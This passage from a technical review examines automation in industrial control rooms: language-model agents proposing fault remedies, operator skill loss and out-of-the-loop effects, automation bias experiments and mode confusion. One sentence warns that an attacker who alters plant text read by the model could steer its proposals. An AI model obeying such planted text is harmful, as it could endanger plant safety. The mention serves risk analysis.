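The experiments did not test diagnosis, one of the hardest parts of an operator's work. The monitoring software supplied the location of the fault, so the language model only had to find a remedy. If the software reported a failed controller when the methanol tank's nitrogen source had actually failed, a simulation of the wrong fault would show that setting the flow manually restored the pressure, and the validator would accept the action. The system would then have to detect that the pressure was still falling and start again with less time left.

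A fault that nobody has modelled is a worse problem. The validator can simulate a stuck valve because an engineer has described how one behaves, but Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot test a remedy for a fault that nobody has characterised. This weakens one of the main arguments for using a language model, that it might handle situations the designers did not foresee. The model may well suggest something sensible, but the validator has no sound basis for accepting it.

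Checking was also easier in the tests than it would be on a real site. In the tutorial's reactor environment, the same simulation serves as both the plant and the validator's model of it, so the validator's predictions are as good as they can be. Real reactors have noisy sensors, worn valves and cooling surfaces in uncertain condition. A proposal that passes narrowly in simulation could fail on a real reactor, and Vyas and colleagues recommend wider safety margins or regular recalibration of the model.

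The language models, by contrast, are less of a limitation now that newer ones exist. Both were small models when OpenAI released them, in 2024 and 2025, and they are now several generations old. A newer model would probably make fewer of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, as GPT-4.1-mini already did, but it would still depend on the diagnosis it receives and on the faults the simulation covers.

The system is fast enough for many process faults. Fifty seconds is acceptable when a tank allows seven minutes, provided that diagnosis has not used up most of that time, but it is far too slow for a compressor that must trip within a fraction of a second. Preparing the system takes much longer, because someone has to collect the plant's diagrams, limits and safety rules, enter them in the knowledge graph and review the safety-critical ones by hand. According to the tutorial, this work is likely to be the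 largest cost of deployment. Changing the language model also requires replaying recorded faults to check that the system behaves as before. Because the model reads text from the plant's records, an attacker who can alter that text might be able to influence its proposals.

Few systems of this type have reached working plants. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 publications, selected from 2,341, that describe industrial agents built on language models or similar general-purpose models. Three-quarters of the systems were prototypes or in early validation, and only eight publications (9.1%) offered evidence related to deployment. The limitations reported most often included unstable or invented output, slow responses and poor performance outside the original setting. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital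 Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) reports high accuracy for such agents in planning and controlling production, but still considers human intervention necessary in safety-critical conditions.

In many plants, the alternative to a language model would be a simpler program. Vyas and colleagues advise against their own method when existing rules cover the problem or when the possible faults are few enough for engineers to write a fixed response to each. The mixing unit nearly fits this description. For four of its five faults, the response is to use the bypass pump, and for the fifth, it is to carry on as before.

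## What more automation does to workload, awareness and recovery from failure

At Yokkaichi a learned controller moves the valves, and the operators watch and take over if necessary. Psychologists studied this arrangement long before machine learning reached control rooms. They worry mainly that the better the automation works, the less prepared the operator will be when it fails. Laboratory experiments support this fairly well, but the few experiments with professional control room crews are inconclusive.

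### What the designer leaves to the operator

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the classic case, mainly about process plants. A designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to remove them automates every task that can be specified, and leaves the operator the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks may not suit a person or fit together, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. On the methanol tank, for example, the controller holds the nitrogen flow steady, but when the flow drops, the operator has to find out why.

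The operator now has to monitor the automatic equipment and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on a display. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail, which took over an hour at FirstEnergy. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

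Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. Plants install computers because they decide faster than a person and consider more factors, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The Yokkaichi operators who telephoned a colleague about unfamiliar valve movements were in this position. Bainbridge concludes that if a person must monitor decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even when these are less efficient.

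Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose gas starts leaking from the methanol tank and the pressure controller responds by opening the nitrogen valve wider. The pressure stays on target while the leak grows, and starts to fall only when the valve is fully open. By then, neither the controller nor an operator who takes over can open the valve any further. Bainbridge recommended that the automatic system also monitor for unusual control movements of this kind. A learned detector that compares the nitrogen flow with the pump rate does this, so it is one of the few forms of extra automation that reduce the problem.

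### Loss of skill and loss of contact with the process

An operator who takes over from the automation may lack practice, or may not know what the plant has been doing. Skill fades over months without use, but even an operator who practised yesterday can be unaware of the plant's state after an hour of quiet.

Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process to a new set point. Experienced operators got it there smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing around the target. An operator who has only watched for a long time may become inexperienced again. On the tank, an operator who lets the pressure overshoot may then cut the nitrogen flow too far. The operator also cannot easily tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own corrections.

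Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would never learn the same skills. Operators seem to have felt this too, since at one automated plant managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

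This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the studies compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones and did not follow the same operators through years of not using the skill. They cannot show how fast the skill fades or how much practice would preserve it.

People who have been watching an automated process are slower to notice a failure and less able to take over than people who have been controlling it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and loss of awareness is central to it. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to rescue the small methanol tank has seven minutes in total, including the time needed to understand what the process is doing.

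*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The crew did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. Experiments have found the same pattern on a smaller scale. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, awareness and manual performance after a failure both got worse with more automation, although workload did not change. Advised participants at the formaldehyde plant also scored lower on some awareness questions, which fits this pattern, with the reservations already described.

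Loss of skill and loss of awareness need different remedies. Practice restores skill, and Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift or, if a plant cannot allow that, a simulator. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves, but practising fast reactions requires a realistic one. Training alone cannot supply awareness, which depends on what the operator has seen and thought about in the past half hour. If a shutdown is cheap and simple, the plant can shut down automatically instead of relying on the operator to take over. Faults that develop within seconds need an automatic response in any case.

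### An experiment with ten levels of automation

If the trouble comes from having nothing to do, automating only part of a task might keep the operator involved. Endsley and Kaber tested this idea with 30 participants in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Their 1997 paper gives more details of the experiment.

University students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen. They received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for boxes that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Endsley and Kaber divided the work into four functions and assigned each to the person, the computer or both. Their ten levels of automation differ from Sheridan and Verplank's.

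| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting an option | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3 | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4 | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5 | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6 | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7 | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8 | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
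| 9 | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work manually for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked the student about the situation. If the experimenters divided the levels of automation evenly among the students, each level had 18 failures across six trials.

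In normal running, students handled the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped to carry out actions but the person still made the plan. After a failure, however, students recovered better if they had been carrying out actions themselves. They took longest to recover, and then handled the fewest boxes manually, after levels 3 and 8, where they had lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley explain that these students were concentrating on future tasks and paid less attention to the present. An operator who enters ten steps of a start-up sequence for the software to run could be slow to recover from a failure for the same reason.

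Level 3 is near the bottom of the scale, so the amount of automation was a poor predictor of recovery. Recovery depended more on which part of the work the computer had taken over.

The results on awareness are also mixed. Students' scores differed between levels of automation only on questions about what the situation meant, and were best at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer made or shared in the selection. Students also reported a lower workload when the computer took over the selection. Not having to make the decision apparently gave them time to understand the situation.

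Performance was worse when person and computer both generated options than when either did so alone. Bainbridge describes a similar finding by Ephrath: a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well. Adding a computer adviser to a control room will probably create some of this extra work, at least until operators know when they can skip their own analysis.

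The experiment's main weakness as a guide to real plants is that its failures were frequent and obvious. Students who lose the automation three times in ten minutes soon learn to expect failures. In a control room, the software may work for months and then fail without any obvious sign.

### Eighteen experiments combined

Single experiments of this size can easily mislead, so Onnasch led a meta-analysis of 18 of them, published in 2014. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises the meta-analysis's prediction as the "lumberjack effect": the higher the tree, the harder it falls. More automation should improve performance and lower workload while the automation works, but reduce awareness and worsen performance when it fails.

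The experiments covered tasks as different as flying and process control, so the team used a common scale, ranking the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, starting from 0 for manual control. A condition ranked higher if the automation acted at a later stage or had more authority within the same stage. These rules could not rank high authority at an early stage against low authority at a later one, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

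They then ranked the outcomes in each experiment and treated two conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_x)(N-T_y)}}$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs of conditions, *C* the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and *D* the number in opposite orders. *T<sub>x</sub>* and *T<sub>y</sub>* are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. For example, an experiment might compare three degrees of automation and find that recovery is significantly worse at the highest than at the other two, which do not differ. Of the three pairs, two are in opposite orders and one is tied on recovery, so τ is −2/√6, or −0.82. It would be the same whether recovery took two seconds longer or two minutes longer, so the method measures how consistently automation helps or harms but gives very little information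 about the size of the effect.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | Rose with more automation | No clear relation | Fell with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in normal running | 16 | +0.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Manual performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Workload as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

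The benefit in normal operation is the best-supported result. The decline after failure is also statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), but it appeared in only five of the nine experiments that looked for it. The result for workload falls just short of significance (*p* = 0.056). It includes Endsley and Kaber's experiment, which the meta-analysis lists as showing a strong rise in workload with more automation, although their abstract reports a lower workload when the computer made the decisions.

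Researchers also often cite the finding that the trade-off is steepest when automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for normal running. Only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the average of −0.90 for that measure is much weaker evidence than it looks. A steeper trade-off at this point is still plausible, because operators who choose actions themselves have to keep thinking about the process.

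### The dispute over real control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in 2018 that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of the four used military personnel, one used air traffic controllers, and one used airline pilots. Their results show no consistent pattern. More automation improved normal performance for the pilots, reduced it in one of the military experiments, and made no significant difference in the other two. The three experiments that measured awareness found no effect on it. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured manual performance after a failure, and it also found no effect.

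That is a fair criticism of how far the meta-analysis applies, but it is weak evidence that the trade-off disappears among professionals. One of the military experiments had six participants and the other had three per condition. Experiments this small will usually miss a real effect, and the ranking method then records the result as "no relation".

Better evidence comes from nuclear plant simulators. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) re-examined four studies carried out between 1998 and 2009. In the 2009 study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when equipment failed. The researchers searched the performance data for signs that operators were out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. Process experts then examined these cases and did not find the expected decline in performance.

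A more basic problem in the 1998 study was how to measure automation. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm this by counting how many controllers, interlocks and protection systems were active, and for how long, but they could get almost any classification depending on the formula they used. Degrees of automation are harder to define in a plant than in a laboratory task, which can have three distinct levels, because a plant has hundreds of automatic devices that do different things at different moments.

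Two experiments from 2002 varied the automation of operating procedures. In the first, on a French simulator, procedures ran more efficiently with more automation (*p* < 0.014), but automation had no significant effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, that they worked alone, and that they did not have to use the procedure software.

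The second experiment is at the centre of the dispute. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes how eight licensed crews of three worked through realistic procedures on a full simulator of a nuclear plant. They used four versions of the procedures, from manual to highly automated. Each run began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, in which the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve to isolate it. A disturbance and later an automatic reactor shutdown then made the stuck valve relevant again.

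More automation did not significantly change workload or how well the crews dealt with the fault, but awareness went up, which contradicts the lumberjack prediction. The increase in awareness was borderline significant when all four versions were compared (*p* = 0.05) and clearer in a test for a steady rise (*p* = 0.01).

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Their most important objection is that the effect concerns failures of the automation, whereas here a valve failed. Software that helps with procedures may well help a crew handle a broken valve. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because the stuck valve also prevented the software from continuing, and the crew had to manage without it. Still, the software did not give a wrong instruction or stop working without warning, the failures that an operator with a machine-learning adviser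 has most reason to fear.

The measure of awareness is also open to question. At the end of each run, operators rated how important eight process measurements had been, and the researchers counted how often the operators agreed with experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that knowing that a valve's position matters is different from knowing whether the valve is open. An operator may also have understood the situation only late in the run. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the questionnaire, arguing that it avoids interrupting the crew and that nobody has properly validated any measure of awareness for process control. Both points are reasonable, but agreement with experts at the end of a run still doesn't show what a crew knew when the valve stuck.

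The operators themselves, however, reported more of the difficulties associated with being out of the loop when there was more automation (*p* < 0.01). Wickens and colleagues think this deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the operators may have been unfamiliar with the new software. If so, operators at a plant that installs such software are likely to have the same difficulties, at least at first.

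Wickens and colleagues also complain that the experiment had too few crews and no measure of routine performance. In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reject the whole critique and keep their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two further scenarios in the same series, which raised the statistical power to 0.94, and still found no effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). This largely answers the complaint about sample size. The experiment still lacks a measure of routine performance, although the French experiment had one and showed the predicted benefit.

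The evidence supports less than either side claims. Automating a procedure does not necessarily make a trained crew worse at handling a fault in the plant. The prediction that awareness always falls as automation increases is wrong, as Endsley and Kaber's own results already suggested. But nobody in this dispute has shown that professional crews recover well when highly automated software is wrong, and the laboratory evidence gives reason to doubt that they do.

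Using students does not by itself disqualify the laboratory results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored three large experiments in which novices carried out common control room tasks. A fourth, with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator, supported the earlier findings. However, the novices were tested on common tasks, and an expert's advantage should be greatest when something unusual happens.

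Recent work has not shown how well operators recover when automation fails. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) examines how similar software affects workload and trust in a simulated nuclear plant, but neither measure can show whether a crew would recover from a wrong instruction. The language-model agents that Vyas and colleagues tested in 2026 handed over to a fallback designed in advance, so no operator needed to recover in those tests.

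Better design may reduce the trade-off. In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens proposed supporting the operator's awareness through transparency, meaning displays that show what the automation is doing and why. Another option is adaptive automation, which changes the machine's share of the work during operation. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reports that this helps in some settings but not reliably in all.

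### When more automation pays

Even if recovery gets worse, more automation can still be the better choice, because failures may be rare enough for the everyday savings to outweigh them. Let *b* be the loss that more automation saves each time it works, *c* the additional loss each time it fails, and *p* the share of events in which it fails. An event here is any occasion on which the automation has something to do, such as a fault that needs a response. The average gain per event is

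$$G=(1-p)\,b-p\,c$$

which is positive as long as

$$p<\frac{b}{b+c}$$

Suppose more automation prevents 2 units of loss in each routine event but adds 60 units in each failure. It then reduces total loss only if it fails in fewer than 2/62 of events, or about 3%. Over 1,000 events with a failure rate of 1%, it prevents 1,980 units of loss and adds 600. At 5%, it prevents 1,900 and adds 3,000.

It takes a long time to show that a system's failure rate is below such a limit. If the true rate were exactly 2/62, the chance of seeing no failures in 92 events would be just under 5%. A plant with one suitable event a week would therefore need almost two years without a failure to show with reasonable confidence that the rate is lower. A simulator can provide events faster, but only of the kinds someone has thought to simulate.

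Reducing the loss from each failure helps as much as making failures rarer. If a good fallback cuts the additional loss from 60 units to 10, the limit on the failure rate rises from 3% to about 17%, and the plant needs far fewer events to show that it meets the limit.

*c* is fixed in the formula, but it probably grows as *p* shrinks. An operator who has not taken over for two years is less skilled and expects trouble less than one who has to take over every week. They also trust the software more, which can turn into complacency. The table below uses invented figures to show how this affects the average gain, with *b* fixed at 2 units.

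| Share of events in which automation fails | Additional loss per failure | Average gain per event |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | −1.10 |
| 2% | 60 | 0.76 |
| 0.5% | 60 | 1.69 |
| 0.5% | 300 | 0.49 |

If the additional loss per failure stays at 60 units, cutting failures from 2% to 0.5% more than doubles the gain. But if operators handle the rarer failures so much worse that the additional loss rises to 300 units, the gain falls to 0.49, and the plant would have been better off with the less reliable system. No experiment has measured how quickly *c* grows in a real control room, so an engineer should try the calculation with several values.

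The same arithmetic explains what Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators. In the last row of the table, training that brought the additional loss back down from 300 units to 60 would save 1.2 units per event. A plant with 50 events a year would save 60 units a year, more than twice what the automation itself was saving.

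## Errors operators make when they work with machine learning

An operator can take over from failing software only after noticing that it has failed. In experiments with automated diagnosis, many participants missed the failure even with contradictory readings in front of them. An automated aid can prevent most of the errors that people make on their own, but it also introduces new errors. These have different causes, so a remedy for one error may not prevent another.

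### Errors with and without an aid

An operator working alone on the methanol tank can miss the falling nitrogen flow, or notice it but blame the controller when the supply has failed. They can diagnose the fault correctly but skip a step, such as turning down the pump while the backup starts. They can also plan every step correctly but type 56 instead of 5.6, an error psychologists call a slip.

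Professionals also make errors without an aid. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (Andersen, 2018) re-analysed a simulator study of five licensed nuclear crews and found signs of biased decisions where the procedures did not fully cover the situation.

Software can reject an entry of 56, list the steps and flag the low flow. The operator then has to judge when to believe the software. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an aid despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem the aid does not report even though other available evidence shows it. The opposite error, ignoring an aid that is right, is called disuse.

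### Following wrong advice

If the adviser reports a failed controller when the nitrogen source has failed, an operator who follows it sets a manual flow and waits for a recovery that won't happen. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured how often people make this kind of error in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

In the study, 56 engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which normally ran by itself. Nine faults could occur, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor. When one did, the student had to identify it, order the matching repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. All the students had first trained for several hours and passed a test.

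One group of students had no software aid, the second received a diagnosis, and the third received a diagnosis with a list of actions. For the fourth, the software also carried out the actions once the student approved. Manzey and colleagues warned the aided groups that the software was imperfect and told them to check every diagnosis. In the main experiment, the software made 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

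| Group | Students who misidentified the last fault |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and automatic actions after approval | 5 of 14 |

Across the three aids, 43% of students followed the wrong diagnosis. The differences between the aids were not significant, but groups of 14 are too small to rule out a real one. Manzey and colleagues also describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots given wrong advice about ice on the aircraft did worse than pilots given none. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the type of icing.

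The aid was still useful when it was right. Aided students then identified almost every fault at the first attempt, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. If an aid is right in a share *r* of cases, and 57% of people still find the fault when it is wrong, the aid increases the total number of correct diagnoses when

$$r\times1.00+(1-r)\times0.57>0.91$$

which gives *r* > 0.79. This is a surprisingly low requirement, and it would probably be lower still in practice, since people check an unreliable aid more carefully. But the calculation treats all wrong diagnoses as equally costly. An aid that is right 95% of the time could still do harm overall if its mistakes are concentrated in the most dangerous faults.

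Other studies found rates far from 43%. Two earlier experiments with similar tasks found 21% and 75%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared American military cadets with 1,592 members of the public on a task unrelated to process control, and found that the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the bias was weak or absent when experts did realistic work. Licensed operators may therefore do better than the students, although they may have had months of correct advice before the first mistake.

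*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, concludes that earlier research conflicts on the effect of time pressure. It is therefore unclear whether an operator with seven minutes to save a tank is more likely to follow wrong advice than one with an hour.

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested practice with failures as a remedy. They gave 88 students the most automated aid, and half received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Every student then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

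| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

One earlier failure cut the overall rate from 20% to 5% (*p* < 0.03). It also lowered the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking carefully afterward. This is a good reason to include wrong diagnoses in simulator training. The total difference is only seven people, though. The students also practiced on the same day as the test, so nobody knows how often a plant would have to repeat the practice.

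### Checking without noticing

Complacency, which means checking too little because the automation usually works, explains only some of the cases in which people follow wrong advice. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment, 7 had left out a necessary check, while the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not checked everything and 4 had checked but could not correctly recall the evidence. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower.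 Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

An operator on the methanol tank could make the same mistake by opening the flow trend and reading 4 cubic metres an hour because that is the value they expect. A plant that requires approval for each action may keep a log of which screens the operator opened. The log can show that the operator skipped a check, but not whether they took in what was on the screen.

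Students also checked less when checking was harder. They completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, where they had to change something in the system and watch the result. Students with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip these tests. On the tank, such a test is the only way to tell a failed controller from a failed source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar effect in a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

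Explanations can reduce that effort, but they need to include any evidence against the suggested fault as well as the evidence for it. "Valve in automatic, flow low" is a true and convincing reason to suspect a failed controller, but it fits a failed source equally well. An explanation also can't help someone who looks at it without taking it in, as 11 students did with the readings.

Asking operators for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's addresses inattention more directly. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, an American research organisation, argues that people who routinely see the AI's output before forming a judgement gradually change how they review safety documents, and can hardly detect the change. In a 2021 online experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think before accepting advice, for example by having them decide first, reduced overreliance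 more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

In a control room this remedy takes time, and an operator who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it. A quicker version would ask the operator to enter a single reading, such as the current nitrogen flow, before showing the recommendation. An operator who has just typed 0.4 is less likely to remember the flow as normal. No control room experiment has shown that this works, but a simulator trial would be easy to run.

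### Missing what the aid does not report

Operators who rely on a detector may stop looking for problems that it does not cover. If the detector was fitted only to pump and nitrogen faults, for example, the tank could be leaking even when there is no alarm. When an operator fails to act because the aid gave no warning, researchers call it an omission error. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) reports a 55% rate of such errors in an experiment by Skitka and colleagues with a very reliable but imperfect aid. The figure is second-hand and may belong to a related experiment, so it is better evidence that these errors are common than of their exact rate.

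The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 shows how a display can reinforce operators' false beliefs about a plant, although it involved no machine learning. It killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a distillation column about 52 metres tall, and for about three hours they pumped liquid in while almost none flowed out.

The level instrument covered only about the bottom 2.7 metres of the column. Its calibration did not match the liquid inside, and once the liquid rose above its range, the reading slowly fell. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, it showed about 2.4 metres when the liquid stood at about 48 metres. One high-level alarm had sounded hours earlier, but crews routinely filled the column beyond that point during start-up. A second, independent alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed, escaped through a vent stack and ignited.

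The operator could have found the error by comparing the flows in and out, but they were on different screens and the system did not calculate the difference. For a column of cross-section *A*, the level should follow

$$h(t)=h(0)+\frac{1}{A}\int_0^t\left(F_{\text{in}}-F_{\text{out}}\right)d\tau$$

where *F*<sub>in</sub> and *F*<sub>out</sub> are the volumes of liquid flowing in and out per hour. A column that receives liquid for three hours and releases none cannot have a falling level. The display was only part of the cause, and the board also criticised fatigue, training, supervision and BP's cost-cutting.

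Machine learning might not have helped. Start-ups are rare, so a detector trained on normal operation would have had few examples of them. A language model summarising the screen could have reported that the level was in range and falling, which would have made the false reading more convincing. A simple flow balance would have been more useful than either tool.

Showing uncertainty is the right remedy for this error if the display does so when the detector raises no alert as well as when it raises one. The display could state which faults the detector covers, when it last received valid data, and whether the plant is in a mode outside the detector's training data. If start-up is such a mode, "No fault detected" would then appear with a warning during start-up. Operators would still need to scan the process regularly without the detector, because a list of covered faults does not show which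 other fault is developing.

### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct advice, sometimes more often than they follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* found this in both of its samples, cadets and the public. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public but were no more willing to accept correct advice, so scepticism alone is a poor training goal.

In a control room, earlier false alerts can make operators ignore a correct one. Operators may also disregard advice because they rely on familiar working methods. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) looked closely at six participants who had the AI adviser at the simulated formaldehyde plant. The one most familiar with industry relied on the written procedures, did not follow the AI and failed. That participant still gave the AI a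 higher trust score than the comparison participant, who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first participant thought the advice would have worked. One case is weak evidence, but it shows why a trust questionnaire may not predict whether operators will use the advice.

Software can also discard good advice before it reaches the operator. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) gave language models the output of a specialised diagnostic tool and asked them for a final diagnosis, using examples from the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. In 394 of the 1,050 combinations of model and case, either the tool or the unaided language model was right, but not both. The tool was right in 295 of these and the language model in 99. The final diagnosis was wrong in 140 (47.5%) of the 295 cases where the tool was right, and in 15 of the 99 where the language model was right.

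Operators made 155 errors in the 394 cases where they disagreed with the tool. Accepting the tool's answer every time would have produced 99. An operator who sees only the final answer cannot know that the tool had found the right fault, so the screen should show both diagnoses when they differ.

Explanations and records of how earlier alerts turned out can help an operator accept a surprising but correct recommendation. Plant managers should be careful about treating every rejection as an error, however, because operators sometimes have information that the software lacks. Someone has to check what happened afterwards to tell disuse from good judgement.

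### Mistaking the mode

Mode confusion occurs when an operator acts as if the system were in a different mode. For example, an operator adjusts a methanol tank's nitrogen valve by hand to correct the pressure, then forgets to return the valve to automatic. The pressure stays steady until the pump speeds up an hour later, and no controller responds to the change in pressure.

Software that sometimes recommends and sometimes acts gives operators more chances to mistake what a click will do. At the formaldehyde plant, participants acknowledged a suggestion and then carried it out themselves. Abbas and colleagues propose a later version that would run the recovery after approval. A similar click could then start moving valves, and an operator used to the old version might click only to show that they had read the message.

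Most research on mode confusion concerns aircraft. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg and killed 87 people. A likely explanation is that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 simulator study in which pilots looked at the mode indicator and still made a mode error. These cases show how the error happens, but not how often it happens in control rooms, where modes change less often and an operator may have to track several hundred controllers.

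The interface should have separate buttons for "read" and "carry out", a mode label beside the valve, and a clear signal when control passes between the operator and the software. Explaining the diagnosis or showing its uncertainty does little here, because operators can understand the fault and still be wrong about whether they or the software is controlling the valve. Simulator practice should include the software handing back control partway through a task, when the operator is most likely to mistake the mode.

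### What learned systems add

Manzey and colleagues chose when their aid would be wrong, but a learned system makes its own mistakes, and some of them are supported by plausible reasoning. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) tested language models that reason at length before acting on a simulated plant. Only 3 of 156 runs ended in a trip. In one of these, GLM-5.2 correctly identified a change in the feed's composition and made the right correction. It then wrongly diagnosed a loss of feed, and its new set points overfilled a column until a protective interlock acted. An operator who had checked the first diagnosis would have had good reason to check less carefully just before the second.

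Fluent wording makes such errors harder to spot. A colleague who is guessing often hesitates, but *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models give advice in the same voice across different subjects, so users who have no way to check the advice themselves can hardly judge it.

A percentage on the screen may not help, because a model's confidence can have little to do with whether it is right. Many classifiers calculate a score *z<sub>i</sub>* for each known fault and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

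$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model converts scores of 6, 2 and 1 for three faults into probabilities of 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%. These always add up to 100%, apart from rounding, even if the real fault is a fourth one that was missing from the training data. The display would then show 97.6% for a wrong diagnosis. Engineers can test confidence on known faults by checking whether diagnoses given 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten. For unknown faults, they need a separate measure, such as an anomaly score, and a way for the software to report that none of its diagnoses fits.

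Retraining an aid can cause operators to miss more of its mistakes, because they have gradually learned where the old version tends to fail. In a hypothetical example, an aid is wrong in 10% of cases, nearly all involving the nitrogen supply. Operators know this and catch 90% of the mistakes, so 1% of all cases go wrong. A retrained version is wrong in only 5% of cases, but these now involve faulty sensors, and operators catch only 40% of them. The share of cases that go wrong rises to 3%, even though the aid makes half as many mistakes. After an update, plants should therefore tell operators which kinds of mistake have changed and let them practise with the new version, since giving them only a higher accuracy figure could make matters worse.

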